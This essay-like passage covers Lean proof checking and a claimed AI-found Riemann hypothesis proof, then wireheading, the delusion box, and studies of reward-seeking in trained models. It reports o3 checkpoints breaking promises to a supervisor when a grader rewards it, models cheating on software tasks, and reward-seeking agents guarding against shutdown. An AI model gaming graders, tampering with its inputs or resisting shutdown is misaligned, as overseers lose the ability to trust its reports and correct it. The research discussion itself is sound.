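The statement is "1 + 1 = 2" and the proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which means that both sides work out to the same value. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, has to confirm this. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

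*n* + 0 = *n*

*n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*)

The second rule reduces S(0) + S(0) to S(S(0) + 0), and the first reduces that to S(S(0)), which is 2, so the kernel accepts the proof. It would reject `rfl` as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3.

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases. For example, 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*, which differs from the first rule because the 0 is on the left. The claim holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If it holds for *n*, then 0 + S(*n*) = S(0 + *n*) = S(*n*), so it also holds for the next number. By induction, it holds for every number. The kernel needs to check only these few steps, whereas someone counting pebbles could test the claim only up to the number of pebbles she had.

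Longer proofs can build on theorems that Lean has already checked. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 of them.

### A verdict that a model can learn from

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares Lean to the chess simulator inside AlphaZero, which can always determine whether a position is checkmate. AlphaZero could therefore keep improving without new data from people. A model can learn mathematics in a similar way by writing many attempted proofs and checking them with Lean. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the ones Lean accepted.

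Lean is also useful outside training. Suppose each of a model's attempts to prove a theorem has a 1% chance of being right. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. About five of the attempts would be right, but without a checker, somebody would have to find them among the wrong ones.

This feedback doesn't depend on what most people believe. Training a model to predict text can reward a common mistake, and human judges can reward an answer they wrongly think is true, but widespread belief in a false theorem wouldn't make the kernel any more likely to accept a proof of it.

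Truth tracking needs a slightly different test in mathematics. A thermometer tracks the temperature if it would have given a different reading in a colder room, but we can't apply that test to whether 7 is prime, because 7 couldn't have failed to be prime. We can ask instead what would have happened if the model had tried to prove a false statement. If the axioms are true and the kernel works properly, Lean would have rejected every attempt. We learn much less from a failure to find a proof. The model may not have searched well enough, or the axioms may not settle the question, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 for some statements about numbers.

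### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s* for which this sum has no finite value. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(*s*) is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an equivalent version of the hypothesis in terms of primes. If every whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, this implies an error of less than about 550. Computers had checked a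 vast number of cases, but checking more could never prove the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no conventional paper, only a short note and the code. The code was about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after checking four things:

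1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in 2025, so nobody had to rely on Claude to say what it was proving.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
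4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because a kernel can have bugs. Aaronson mentions past bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, so a model could use one bug to "prove" any statement. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses, though he saw no sign that this had happened. Two of the checkers in the fourth step reduce this risk further because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

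In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. It passed Rubinstein's checks too, including checks by six different kernels. A mistake in the reasoning seems very unlikely to have survived these checks.

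### A theorem that compiles but says the wrong thing

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it can't verify that the statement is "the one you meant to prove" (MIT lecture notes, 2026).

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example of a formal statement that differs from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean using its natural numbers, which include 0. The statement compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

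Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover that mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify and the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only a reader who knew Fermat's theorem would notice the problem.

Even experts can find it hard to check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in around 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so. In the same month, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about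 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof does provide some evidence. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition had put the wrong group on the list in place of a real one, the list would be incomplete and the theorem would be false. A definition that was too broad could still go undetected, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

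Lean is almost exactly the kind of machine Harnad had in mind when he posed the symbol grounding problem. Its kernel combines symbols by explicit rules, without using their meanings. Nothing in it connects "1 + 1 = 2" to numbers, yet its results are reliable, because a valid proof guarantees that the theorem is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. Someone unsure whether the symbols refer to numbers or to something else with the same structure can still be confident that the theorem holds either way. The checker therefore establishes truth without settling what the symbols refer to, which is left to people.

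It also doesn't supply understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation of the proof with the help of AI, but its second draft, at 265 pages, still reduces the result to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. De Toffoli and Duede have a good case that something valuable is missing. But their complaint is about what people have learned from the proof, and understanding it wouldn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

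Lean can confirm what a piece of mathematics implies, but not that it describes anything physical. One theorem on Hales's list of formalised results is that, under a certain outside force, a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit. Engineers use these equations to calculate how liquids and gases flow, but real water doesn't blow up this way. The equations treat water as continuous when it is made of molecules, so they would stop describing it long before its speed became infinite. People need measurements to find out where the equations apply.

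### Did Claude borrow its mathematics from people?

A defender of physical grounding can reply that the proof depended on people with bodies. People learned to count using fingers and pebbles, chose axioms that agreed with their experience of counting and measuring, and wrote the mathematics in Claude's training data. They also wrote the formal statement. Alpöge guided the search through what Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls "judicious and patient prompting".

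This is a good reply to the question of what gives the model's words their meaning. Claude may well borrow the reference of "prime" from human mathematicians, as a text-only model may borrow the reference of other words.

The reply is much weaker as an explanation of how the proof came to be correct. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 by following an account of the proof that mathematicians had published in 1995. Claude had no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to follow. A human mathematician was working on a different approach, but he said his 940-page manuscript was far from ready, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

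Formal checking can also expose mistakes in the human sources. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the team behind Axiom's proof, report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems they needed, which they had to prove another way.

The defender might add that a machine could never have got this far without starting from human mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, so human examples aren't necessary in every formal subject. But the rules of chess define what counts as winning. A system that began with only axioms and a proof checker could prove endless trivial facts, with little basis for judging that the zeros of the zeta function were worth studying. Human experience may therefore have been essential for choosing the question, even though it didn't determine the answer.

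### Numbers are not carrots

The other reply is that numbers aren't physical things, so success in mathematics shows nothing about whether a machine without a body can know about the physical world. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues similarly that mathematics "is not reality" but a language for describing it. The commenter adds that a system that checks its ideas only against human abstractions may become very good at reproducing human misconceptions.

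This reply concedes that not every kind of truth tracking needs contact with a physical environment, unless mathematical statements are neither true nor false. Even if mathematics is only a game with symbols, as some philosophers think, there is still a fact about whether a given statement follows from given axioms, and people often get it wrong. Claude and Lean got it right without sensing anything. Lean runs on physical computers, and a faulty chip could spoil a check, but the chips don't have to detect prime numbers in their surroundings.

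The Riemann hypothesis even has consequences for what people will observe. If it is true and someone counts the primes up to a larger number than anyone has tried before, the total will fall within the limits the hypothesis sets, provided that the computer works correctly. No proof about primes can show that the computer works correctly, because that is a physical question.

The reply succeeds against any attempt to extend the result to ordinary facts about the world. The axioms of mathematics don't determine how easily a wet carrot slips out of a gripper or whether a bridge is open tonight. A formal proof that a bridge can carry a lorry would need the strength of its steel as a premise, and every step could be valid even if that premise were wrong.

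Byrnes calls Lean an external source of "infinite perfect judgment" for formal mathematics, but says that no such source exists for economics, law or moral philosophy. Lean's bugs make "perfect" a slight exaggeration. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof assistants, by judging whether ideas were plausible and fitted together. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". That may include a good deal of engineering, but testing steel requires a physical sample or measurements of one.

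## The delusion box: goals about the world and goals about inputs

Suppose a company rewards a machine for making steel that passes a strength test. The machine can earn the reward by making stronger steel or by tampering with the gauge. If it understands gauges, it will predict that tampering won't strengthen the steel. That prediction will stop it from tampering only if its goal is strong steel rather than a high reading.

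A lamp beside the thermostat's sensor could produce the desired reading while the room went cold. The thermostat can't put a lamp there itself, but a more capable agent could. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would do something like this.

### A box that rewrites observations

The "delusion box" is an imaginary device placed between an agent and everything it observes. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and a short program, *d*, to the box. The environment sends back an observation *o*, the box applies *d* to it, and the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that gives the agent whatever observations it chooses. The box represents any means of controlling one's own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward.

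Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that all maximise expected value but value different things. A reinforcement-learning agent values a reward signal that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. A goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal as early as possible. It judges success by its observations, so it uses the box when faking them would be quicker than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent values correctly predicting its next observation, which it can make easy by having the box show something monotonous.

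A knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It can learn little about the outside world from a box that shows only what the agent has programmed, so it has good reason not to alter its observations. Ring and Orseau concluded that only this agent, of the four, behaved as its designers intended.

Prediction error improved the models trained on text and on orbits, but those models couldn't choose their data. An agent that controls its data, like the prediction-seeking agent, can avoid errors by making the data easy to predict, which limits how much prediction error can correct it.

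### Cleaning the floor or faking it

Suppose a robot's reward at each step is the share of the floor that its sensors report as clean. If it cleans, 60% of the floor is clean and it receives 0.6. If it uses a delusion box instead, the whole floor stays dirty, and it receives 1 if the box works and 0 if it doesn't. It estimates an 80% chance that the box will work.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected share of floor clean |
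|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Use the box | 0.8 | 0 |

A robot that values its reward signal uses the box, because 0.8 is more than 0.6, while one that values a clean floor keeps cleaning. The second robot knows that it programmed the box, so a reading of 1 is no evidence that the floor is clean. The robots can agree about every fact in the table and differ only in which column they try to increase.

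Ring and Orseau's own comparison is less favourable to the box, because they allow that honest work might earn the full reward of 1 if no box exists. Let *P* be the probability that there is a working box and *r̄* the average reward for honest work when there is one. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and honest work is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box if *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r̄*). If *r̄* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71, so a probability of 0.8 is still enough.

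Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between the two kinds of agent in a pair of formulas. If *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, the value of the action is

Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *P*(*r* | *s*) × *r* for an agent that values its reward *r*, and

Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*) for an agent that values states, where *u*(*s*) measures how good a state is.

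The reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. Unlike an agent that values reward, an agent that values states of the world would not enter the machine.

Researchers call this kind of tampering "wireheading". The name comes from an experiment published in 1954, in which rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains.

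### Goals that refer to a model

An agent can't inspect the state of the world directly, so it needs some other way to calculate *u*(*s*). *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculate utility from variables in the model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

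One of his examples shows why such an agent would avoid the box. A switch that the agent can see stays in one position for four steps and then moves to a random position, which may be the same one. The agent's utility is 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is certain to be right three times in four and has an even chance the fourth time, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it permanently replaces its view of the switch with a picture of its own, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

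The agent avoids the box because it needs new evidence. If it had already learned how the environment worked, and the environment were perfectly predictable, it would neither lose nor gain anything by using the box. Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't rewrite its utility function to make self-delusion attractive, because it judges any change by its present utility function, which gives it no reason to make this one.

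Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a similar remedy for an agent with a built-in device that scores outcomes. An agent whose goal is to get high scores from the device has a reason to hack it. The remedy is for the agent to use the device as it is now to score the predicted results of each plan, so that any plan to hack the device gets a low score.

Such an agent still needs an accurate model. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, a robot that didn't realise the box was on would take the false reading as evidence of a clean floor. Unlike the robot that values its reward signal, it would be making a mistake about the world, which better evidence could correct.

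The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests using a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent would later match to something in its model. The match may fail. Everitt and Hutter also warn that it may be very hard to write a goal in terms of a neural network's internal states if the designers can't interpret those states.

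Everitt and Hutter instead let the agent learn what is valuable by treating rewards as evidence. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because a falsified reward would look like evidence that the current state is excellent. They therefore forbid any action that would make the rewards the agent expects to see inconsistent with its beliefs about what is valuable. For example, a chess program that knows nothing about which positions win might give each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1 a probability of one third. If it planned to rig its sensor, it would be certain of seeing 1, and this mismatch rules the plan out. The method depends on giving the agent suitable beliefs about what might be valuable, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that reliably.

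### Pain and pain scores

People care about many things they can't observe. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, points out that someone can value the happiness of a stranger she will never meet. She also wants people to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may mistake a grimace for a smile. Statisticians call a quantity that has to be inferred from other evidence a latent variable. Human values mostly concern latent variables in people's own models of the world. The essay uses "the pointers problem" to mean the problem of finding what, if anything, in a machine's model corresponds to those variables, which is necessary for the machine to serve human values.

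Suppose a hospital wants a robot to relieve patients' pain. The robot's model includes both the patients' pain and the pain scores on their charts. A drug relieves pain in 70% of patients, and when it works, the nurses record a low score. Changing the charts always produces a low score but relieves nobody. If the robot's goal is to reduce pain, it gives the drug. If its goal is to reduce the scores, it changes the charts, because this lowers the score every time instead of 70% of the time.

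A better world model wouldn't stop the robot from changing the charts. The robot already predicts the effects of both actions correctly, and greater accuracy might only help it find easier ways to change the scores. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve many goals must contain an accurate model. But the model doesn't determine which of those goals the agent will pursue when nobody assigns one. If the reward depended only on the charts, training like MuZero's wouldn't even require the model to have a variable for pain.

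Training data may not distinguish the two goals either. If every chart was accurate during training, reducing pain and reducing scores would have earned the same rewards. It would then be unclear which goal training had favoured, much as it was unclear whether selection favoured catching flies or catching small dark things.

Asking people what they want can produce a similar error. In the essay's main example, a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds for her to rank. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks it as highly as a similar world without one. She ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news. The machine may infer that she wants killings kept out of the news, even though she answered honestly.

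The machine could instead ask her to rank its possible actions. She would then have to predict each action's consequences, and she might lack the concepts to do so. The essay notes that the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world.

Some human concepts may also refer to nothing. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world could satisfy a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If the machine adopts her model of the world, it may make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to her value. This is less of a problem for concepts such as "tree". Trees form a repeating pattern that helps with prediction, so a very different mind would probably recognise them too.

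Correctly identifying what people want may not be enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of it. An agent whose goal was to satisfy people's wants, whatever they were, could have a reason to give everyone the drug, because the new wants would be easier to satisfy. This agent would have no false beliefs and would measure people's wants correctly.

### A real room and a camera

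A physical environment doesn't solve the problem if the agent's goal concerns its inputs. Suppose the cleaning robot has a real body in a real room, and its goal is for its camera to show a clean surface. It can achieve this by parking in front of a white wall, leaving the floor dirty. To do this, it needs to represent the wall accurately and control its wheels well, so it has the sensorimotor grounding that Harnad wanted.

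A body can even make the problem worse by giving a robot more ways to control what it senses. Ring and Orseau expect any agent in the real world to have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its inputs. A program that only receives a fixed set of recordings can't act to get easier ones.

Physical danger might seem to help, since a robot that spends all day facing a wall may run out of power or be unable to avoid an accident. Ring and Orseau studied this kind of danger by letting the environment overwrite the agent's program. In the simplest case, the box falsifies only the reward, and the agent's other inputs are accurate. They argued that the best possible reward-seeking agent would then behave exactly like one whose only goal was to preserve its program, because once it had set its reward to the maximum, only losing the program could lower that reward.

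Such an agent would have a strong reason to track the truth about its power supply and about anyone who might switch it off, but no reason to care whether the floor was clean unless that affected its survival. Danger can therefore make an agent's beliefs more accurate without giving it the goal its designers intended.

### Breaking a promise when the grader rewards it

The agents in these arguments have reward as their goal by definition. It is harder to establish whether trained models pursue reward, because a model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave alike whenever the intended behaviour earns a high score.

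In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders, the automated programs that score their answers. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, none of which had received safety training. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about this and gave an even number.

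For their main method, they generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise that as a test.

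Both copies then took a coding test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
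| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader, and the difference between its two rates was about five times the early version's. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Without any of the documents, the late version broke its promise nearly as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. A test that pressured the model to falsify reports showed a similar difference.

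They also tested harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union laws. Its choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't just become more responsive to preferences in general.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. For one style of code, reversing the grader's preference had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the model that had learned to cheat.

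This is good evidence that the late version's behavior depended on what it thought would earn a reward. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. It also doesn't show how the finished o3 would have behaved after safety training.

Released models have exploited their tests too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in 50% of attempts, measuring length by the time a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure a reliable measure of the model's abilities, but the difference shows how much a model can raise its score without doing the intended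 task.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants a high score. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned always to skip difficult tests, which it might do out of habit, without representing the grader. They take the general point from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that a system can reliably act in ways that earn reward without a concept of reward.

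A common form of reinforcement learning shows how this is possible. After the model takes an action *a* in situation *s* and receives a reward *r*, training changes its parameters by

η × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *b* is an average reward and η sets the size of the step. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to the action, and the last term is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. An above-average reward therefore strengthens whatever produced the action. The model doesn't need to receive *r* as an input or predict it (though some systems, such as MuZero, do predict rewards).

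If the cleaning robot had never blocked its camera during training, training would have strengthened only its cleaning. It might later learn that facing a wall would earn more reward and still have no inclination to do it. Similarly, an animal can want food without wanting to spread its genes.

Training can also produce a goal that is neither the reward nor what the designers wanted. Højmark and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

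Turner's point is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training method alone that a system must want reward. Ring and Orseau's argument applies to agents that choose actions by predicting their reward, and a trained network may not work that way. Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to get models to exploit tests through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected this was because the Qwen 3 models tended not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another.

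But habit alone doesn't easily explain the late version of o3. Both copies had the same earlier training, so any habit of finishing tasks would have been equally strong in each before the researchers gave them the documents. Different beliefs about the grader and the leadership then led them to break promises at rates of 87% and 9%. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours attention to the grader because working out what it rewards helps with many different tasks. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were rewarded or graded as this kind of training continued.

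The experiments don't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both. The two motives could lead to different behaviour if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that sought approval only as a means would no longer have a reason to do so.

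## A bacterium and a trained agent: whose goals are they?

o3 acquired its tendency to break promises in training that people designed, whatever it was pursuing when it broke them. Some philosophers and biologists think a machine's goals therefore belong to its designers, whereas even a bacterium has goals of its own.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds sugar by comparing the concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. It swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the concentration is rising it tumbles less often, so it gradually moves towards the sugar. A program trained by reward to play a video game also does more of whatever has led to good results. If the bacterium has a goal of its own and the program doesn't, the difference must come from something other than their behaviour.

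### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

The best-known account of the difference comes from the enactive approach to cognitive science, which holds that minds develop out of the way living things keep themselves alive. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use it to explain what robots lack. Their argument, which draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, has five steps:

1. A cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, the fats form a membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions in which the proteins can run the metabolism. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis".
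2. The cell has to keep doing it. A homing torpedo is still a torpedo when it is switched off, but a cell that permanently stops working falls apart.
3. Some conditions therefore help the cell to continue and others threaten it, whatever anybody thinks about them.
4. The cell acts on this difference before it is too late. It swims towards sugar before it starves, and away from some poisons before they kill it. Enactivists call this ability "adaptivity".
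5. The cell therefore has a goal of its own, which is to go on existing, and its surroundings mean something to it. Sugar is food for the bacterium as well as a chemical that it detects.

On this view, giving a robot sensors and motors isn't enough to give it goals of its own. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but calling one of them "thirst" doesn't mean the robot needs water. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) allows that a robot body could in principle solve the symbol grounding problem, but doubts that it could replace feelings that come from an organism's own values.

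The first four steps are mostly biology, and the fifth is the weakest. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that it doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. A candle flame also exists only while it keeps burning, and a draught is bad for it in the same thin sense, yet nobody thinks a flame has goals. Enactivists can reply that a flame's parts don't build one another as a cell's do, but it isn't obvious why building one's own parts should create a goal. Adaptivity is a better reason to treat flames and cells differently, because a flame does nothing to avoid a draught.

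### Standards without a past

In teleosemantics, a frog's snap at a pellet is a mistake because of what helped earlier frogs survive. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, replace this history with what the organism needs now. They say the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on that pumping, and the heart depends on them in turn. On this view, Swampman's heart would have this function from its first beat.

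Barandiaran and Rama explain an organism's goals by how they fit together. They reject defining a goal as whatever state a system tends to reach, because every organism eventually dies, so death would be its main goal and it could never fail at anything. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale, finds none in the fridge or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets some at a café. Her behaviour has a goal because she starts it for a purpose, adjusts it when something gets in the way, and stops or tries something else depending on whether it worked. The drink also serves wider goals, such as feeling at ease with her friends. The highest goal is the continuation of the whole web of habits that makes her who she is.

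A mistake then shows up as a conflict within this web. Their main example is a well-known error in babies, who often reach for a toy where they have repeatedly found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. This habit conflicts with the baby's goal of finding the toy, so the reach is a mistake by the baby's own standard. The thermostat had no second goal or measurement that could provide such a standard.

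This version is also easier to apply to machines, because habits can maintain themselves without metabolism. A habit grows stronger each time someone acts on it. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) reports that engineers have found it difficult to build robots that physically produce themselves, and that some researchers hope to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour instead. Barandiaran and Rama require a network of habits that depend on one another, and they compare an isolated habit to a parasite.

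### Jaeger's case against programs

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Jaeger (2023) concludes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". People supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. He thinks this is true even of a language model with an objective as general as completing phrases.

He also argues that a program can't produce itself the way a cell does. A cell's genes specify the proteins that read and copy those genes, so its "software" and "hardware" make each other. A program doesn't make the computer it runs on, and it doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence. Its owner can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that language models have a boundary of sorts, because they are files, but don't build it themselves.

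Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, and researchers have made self-producing patterns in simple computer worlds. But he thinks a simulation would leave out essential features of life. To have goals as an organism does, an algorithm would need to generate its own hardware to suit its own purposes. He doubts that anyone will achieve this soon, if ever.

Jaeger is less convincing when he says that algorithms live in a "small world", where every problem is well defined and nothing is hidden, while organisms live in a large and ambiguous one. This may be true of a chess program, but the designers of a robot that pushes a stiff door define only what its sensors can measure, not what the door will do. A bacterium has a limited set of receptors too. Jaeger also infers that software is extremely unlikely to achieve general intelligence. That is a separate question from whose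 goals a system pursues, because a system could be very good at pursuing goals that somebody else gave it.

### Picking up a key

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some programs have goals, and that a program's training determines whether it has them. He compares two neural networks. AlexNet learns to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, in which training supplies the correct label after each guess. AlexNet's guesses don't affect which picture comes next. DQN learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Training gives it the change in score, but not the best move, and each move affects what it sees next. To play well, it has to learn which moves make later rewards possible.

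DQN does this by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each move, training shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action there and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose opening a door ends the game and earns 10 points, but the program needs a key to open it, and picking up the key earns nothing. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. When the program first opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. With practice this estimate approaches 9. If the program then has to choose between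 the key and a coin worth 1 point, it will take the key.

Butlin says that such a program acts for a goal, because it has learned to pick up the key for the sake of what this leads to. He defines an agent as anything whose outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive to how those outputs affect what happens to it next and how much reward follows. This rests on the same idea as teleosemantics, with training in place of natural selection. A history of selection gives a heart a function but not a goal, whereas a whole system gets a goal when the process that shaped it is sensitive to these effects.

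History is therefore essential for Butlin too. He wouldn't count a network trained to copy DQN's moves from examples as an agent, even if it played identically. He accepts that Swampman wouldn't be one at first either. A language model isn't an agent after pre-training, because its predictions don't affect the text it receives next. Reinforcement learning can change this, so o3 is a much better candidate for agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that a system that plans ahead using a model of its environment may even act for reasons.

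Butlin and the enactivists seem to disagree about both the bacterium and the game-playing program. Bacteria evolved their response to sugar rather than learning it, so his definition appears to exclude them, though he leaves its application to biology for later work. One reason they disagree is that Butlin asks what explains a system's behaviour, while enactivists also ask whether success is good for the system.

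### Genes and reward functions

A bacterium didn't choose its genes, just as DQN didn't choose its reward. If a goal counts as "imposed from outside" whenever it originated outside the agent, then the bacterium's goals are imposed too.

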